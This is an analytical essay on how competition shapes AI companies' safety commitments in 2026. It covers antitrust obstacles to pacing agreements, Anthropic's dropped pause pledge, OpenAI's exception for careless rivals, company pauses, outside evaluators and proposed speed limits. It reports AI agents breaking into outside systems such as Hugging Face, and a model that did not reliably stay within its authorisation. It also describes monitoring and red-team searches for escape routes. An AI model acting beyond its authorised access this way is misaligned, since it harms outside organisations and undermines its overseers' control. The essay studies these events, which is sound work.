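Separate companies that agree on common limits face a legal obstacle in the United States. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a promise among AI developers to slow down could count as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and existing exemptions give only partial protection. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Later that month, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers.

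Critics suspect the leading companies want protection from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller company Cohere, objected that a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

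Companies may not need an antitrust waiver to share warnings. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said he saw no need for one to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. In 2014 the American antitrust authorities said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Sharing an accident report therefore carries much less legal risk than agreeing to pause, although only a pause would remove the pressure to race.

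The objection is serious because a safety pact and a cartel both delay better products, so they can look the same to customers. Even honest companies might choose the wrong pace, since a pact they wrote themselves would serve their own interests first, as the common rule does in Gan's model. That pace could be too slow for their customers or too fast for everyone else.

A public authority could avoid part of this problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey the same law do not have to bargain with one another over speed. If the limit applied only to models above a dangerous level of capability, small developers could enter the market without paying for the same inspections as the leaders. The largest companies would still lobby over where to set that level, and they would know more than the authority about what their models could do.

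## What has competition done to safety at AI companies?

Until governments limit the pace of AI, each developer decides for itself what it must do before building or selling a dangerous model. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their rules, and both have revised them so that their precautions depend partly on what their competitors do. The reasons they gave are the most direct evidence that rivalry weakens safety commitments.

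### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying the policy "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy listed the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable at each level of capability. The pledge to pause applied regardless of what other developers did.

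Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what it expected competitors to do.

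The new policy still contains some promises about competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close to having one. | It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
| Every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained. | It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. |
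| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. |

None of the promises to delay applies when a careless competitor is close behind, even though the race models predict that developers will be most tempted to cut safety when the race is close. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, which it expects to lack in many cases. If competitors hide their best AI models, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's theoretical models, Anthropic may never have to delay.

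The policy also lists what Anthropic will do alone and what it thinks every developer should do. For AI that could help someone with a basic science degree make a known type of biological weapon, Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard. For AI that could replace a large team of top researchers, it thinks developers should show that even hackers backed by the strongest states could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself plans security research, monitoring and testing for such AI, but does not guarantee that it will meet that standard. Competition could explain why Anthropic promises less for the most dangerous systems, but Anthropic may also not know how to protect them.

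Anthropic may have had reasons besides rivalry for dropping the pledge. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold in automating AI research. A company that might soon have to pause has a reason to rewrite the rule even without competitors.

Legal exposure is a weaker explanation. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. But Anthropic deals with that law in a separate document.

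Earlier versions of the pledge already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the danger. Under the new version, Anthropic does not have to wait for a rival to pass the threshold. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The change removed an obligation, so its effect on safety depends on what Anthropic does when pausing is expensive.

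### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own exception in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles models that could cause severe harm. When it announced the April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the next day.

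OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition limits how far standards could fall. If every developer followed it, none could lower its standards to another's level, so they could not keep lowering them in response to one another. But a single developer without such a rule could still lead all the others to lower their standards almost to its own. The third condition may also be easy to meet, because a company can argue that its model adds little risk once a rival has released a similar one.

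Both documents show that competition affected what the companies promised, but not that it led either company to release a more dangerous model. In 2026, OpenAI made its precautions stricter after its agents attacked another company.

### Why did the companies pause?

About five weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 18 August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) described a two-week pause in training that prepares models for release.

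*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If every task needs that much more, the same chips do about a sixth less work. Such measurements of the trade-off between safety and speed at a leading developer are rare.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and began releasing the model two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

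Later that month, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it to incidents over the summer.

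Safety concerns are a plausible reason for both pauses, because agents that aren't running can't break into other computers. But OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Hugging Face had already made the July attack public, and a company whose software breaks into other people's computers may face lawsuits, which even a developer with no competitors would want to avoid.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, since no harm to outsiders had forced it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the model as one that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But holding it back also made commercial sense, because customers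 don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. A model must pass a safety review before staff can use it for practical work, and another before customers can. OpenAI acknowledges that these new requirements slow its releases.

Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations too. The company explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted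 the decision. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic announced the delay at a commercially convenient time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that the company had raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. The announcement could not reduce the amount already raised, but it could still have hurt the share price, which had fallen below its initial level the week before. The shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to see the delay as a serious loss, although other news may have affected the price. The pause was also only partial, because smaller research projects continued.

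Critics and defenders of Anthropic can each list choices that support their view. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin's list included $500 billion of deals for computing power, the dropped pledge to pause, and a remark by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with sacrifices the company had made, such as strict filtering of biological information, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He accepted that people could suggest a hidden motive for each. The lists show that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but not how often it refuses to.

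### How much more would Anthropic do if others had to?

Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competition matters to it. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. He fears that models which improve their successors without a break could advance faster than people can control. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, so it wants everyone to wait about four to six times as long as it is willing to wait alone.

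Competition may not explain the whole difference. Amodei might have asked for a long wait because he expected lawmakers to shorten it, and Anthropic may lengthen its own wait with experience. The two rules may also cover different models. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes the proposed legal wait as applying to much more capable models, while Anthropic's applies to any new frontier model. A company might reasonably wait longer after a larger advance.

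### How soon did outsiders learn of the break-ins?

OpenAI's incident report, Anadolu Agency and the Press Trust of India give the dates of three incidents.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. | From April | Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July. |
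| An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot. | 20 September | OpenAI disclosed it by 25 September. |

Hugging Face itself noticed the attack, so it could defend its systems and warn others within days. But it could not stop the attack at its source, because only OpenAI could shut down the agents. OpenAI didn't identify them as its own until a week after the attack ended.

Anyone outside Anthropic whom its models affected in April, and who hadn't noticed, had no warning for about three months, and so could not check for damage or close the route the models had used. We can't tell from the dates alone whether Anthropic kept the break-ins secret or didn't know about them. The tests were misconfigured, so staff may have believed the models were attacking a simulation. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the publicity may have led it to look for similar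 incidents in its own tests.

An early disclosure can still give a misleading account of the cause. According to thezvi, Calvin complained that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from the letter. The Soviet delegation in Vienna in 1986 was similarly selective, discussing the operators' errors but not the control rods. The research groups METR and Redwood published outside reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about six weeks after it happened, whereas independent investigators had to wait thirteen years to visit Sverdlovsk.

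These were the incidents that somebody disclosed. If a company discovers that its model has entered an outside system without doing visible damage, it may be able to keep quiet. Competition increases the temptation to do so, because rivals can use the news to win customers. But a company may disclose an incident itself because it expects an employee, a victim or an evaluator to reveal it anyway.

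### What had coordination produced by December 2026?

By August, people were arguing about whether leading developers should slow down. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, traces many of the disagreements to different expectations about how fast AI would otherwise advance. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry control the pace together, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

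According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported independent auditors and shared standards but stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and a common way to report incidents.

Outside evaluation made the most progress. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes the terms Anthropic announced in October. Six METR employees would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic could ask them to remove confidential details in categories agreed beforehand, such as the design of its models, but it could not stop them from publishing. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

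The evaluators are not allowed to own shares in the company or receive money from it, which should make them stricter than New York's emissions garages were with their customers. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator. And because there was no agreed limit on speed, METR could tell the public how quickly Anthropic was moving, but not whether the company had broken a promise to its competitors.

The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September was slower to produce results. After nine weeks, its main result was a timetable that officials set on 3 December when they met the six companies that had signed it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of December. By the end of January 2027, each was to have minimum standards for internal controls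 and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter requirements, but the question is reasonable. Gan pointed out that the accord also lets the companies go as fast as they like.

On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits on speed or capability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a broader limit on the pace of development. It would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block the training or release of a dangerous model.

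A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that society limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and raise that limit as safety techniques improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Diario TI points out that OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's proposal relies on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei wants the limits set in law.

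OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code.

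A shared measure would make a common limit easier to enforce. Without a limit, rivals might only learn from published scores who is ahead, and judging by the race models, that knowledge can be dangerous.

Cooperation with China had begun on a small scale. In September the White House had announced a hotline on which the two governments could report AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. The two countries also agreed to hold talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A hotline could help prevent one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it does not commit either side to slow down or admit inspectors.

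### Can talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh described three dangers. Talk of a race can make governments fearful and less willing to discuss safety, even if nobody is racing. A real race can lead developers to neglect safety, and the winner may have too much power. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh suggested that leaders present AI as something countries can develop for their common benefit.

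ÓhÉigeartaigh applied the argument to China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence before the United States, and thought it was more interested in using AI throughout the economy. American leaders who insist there is a race could persuade China to join one.

The missile gap supports this argument, since the United States built missiles partly in response to a Soviet force that did not exist. The history of AI companies also gives it some support, because concern about how another developer would behave helped to create both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2015, before they founded OpenAI with others, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, partly because they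 wanted a stronger focus on safety.

But a government can also underestimate its rival, as American intelligence did before the first Soviet atomic bomb. Some Chinese companies openly aim to build AGI, whatever their government's priorities are.

Amodei opposes a complete pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His concern is that a careful developer that slows down may hand the lead to a less careful one. Suppose the less careful rival has a chance $p$ of winning, and a delay by the leader would raise that chance by $q$. The delay would lower the risk of disaster from the leader's AI from $r$ to $r'$, while the rival's AI carries a higher risk $R$. The delay reduces the overall risk if

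$$(1-p-q)(r-r')>q(R-r)$$

The left side is the benefit of a safer leader, and the right side is the harm from making a rival's victory more likely. In an invented example, the delay raises the rival's chance of winning from 20 to 30 per cent and cuts the risk from the leader's AI from 10 to 7 per cent. The delay is then worthwhile unless the risk from the rival's AI exceeds 31 per cent, about three times the leader's original risk.

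People may therefore disagree about a delay because they disagree about how careless the rival is, or because they are counting different dangers. Someone who fears Chinese domination as much as an accident would add it to $R$, and a Chinese official could do the same for American domination. If both governments do so, each has a reason to hurry.

A six-week delay would also use up only a fifth to a third of the lead that closed models have over open ones. In July 2026, the best open models, most of them Chinese, trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. The leader could lose less ground than that, because developers who learn from it have less to copy when it slows down. It would lose more if many such delays followed.

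### What would the companies have done without rivals?

Measuring competition's effect on safety would require knowing how the same companies would have behaved without it. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, which suggests that it might have paused for longer without them. Or it might have tested its agents more slowly and never needed the pause. A monopoly might also have been careless without the public finding out. In July, the public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face, a separate company.

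Competition may even have improved some precautions. Amodei thinks that careful companies attract talented staff and that other companies copy them to avoid losing recruits, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Amodei has a stake in this account, and it doesn't show that those companies adopted the practices.

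thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pulls its competitors into a faster race for superintelligence at the same time. He also thinks the precautions at the top of this race are still inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he believes that a leading company has more influence over the others.

OpenAI paused in August and September, and Anthropic announced its delay in November, but this order doesn't show why Anthropic delayed. Anthropic may have found it easier to slow down once its main competitor had, as the models of restraint would predict. Or both companies may have reacted to the same break-ins and the same warnings about AI that speeds up its own development.

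Anthropic's next decisions may be more informative. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. Anthropic has also said it will extend its training delay if its security work is not good enough by then. If a competitor releases a much stronger model and Anthropic then starts training before finishing that work, competition will be the most likely reason. Commercial timing will be a much less convincing explanation for Anthropic's restraint if it extends the delay while a competitor pulls ahead.
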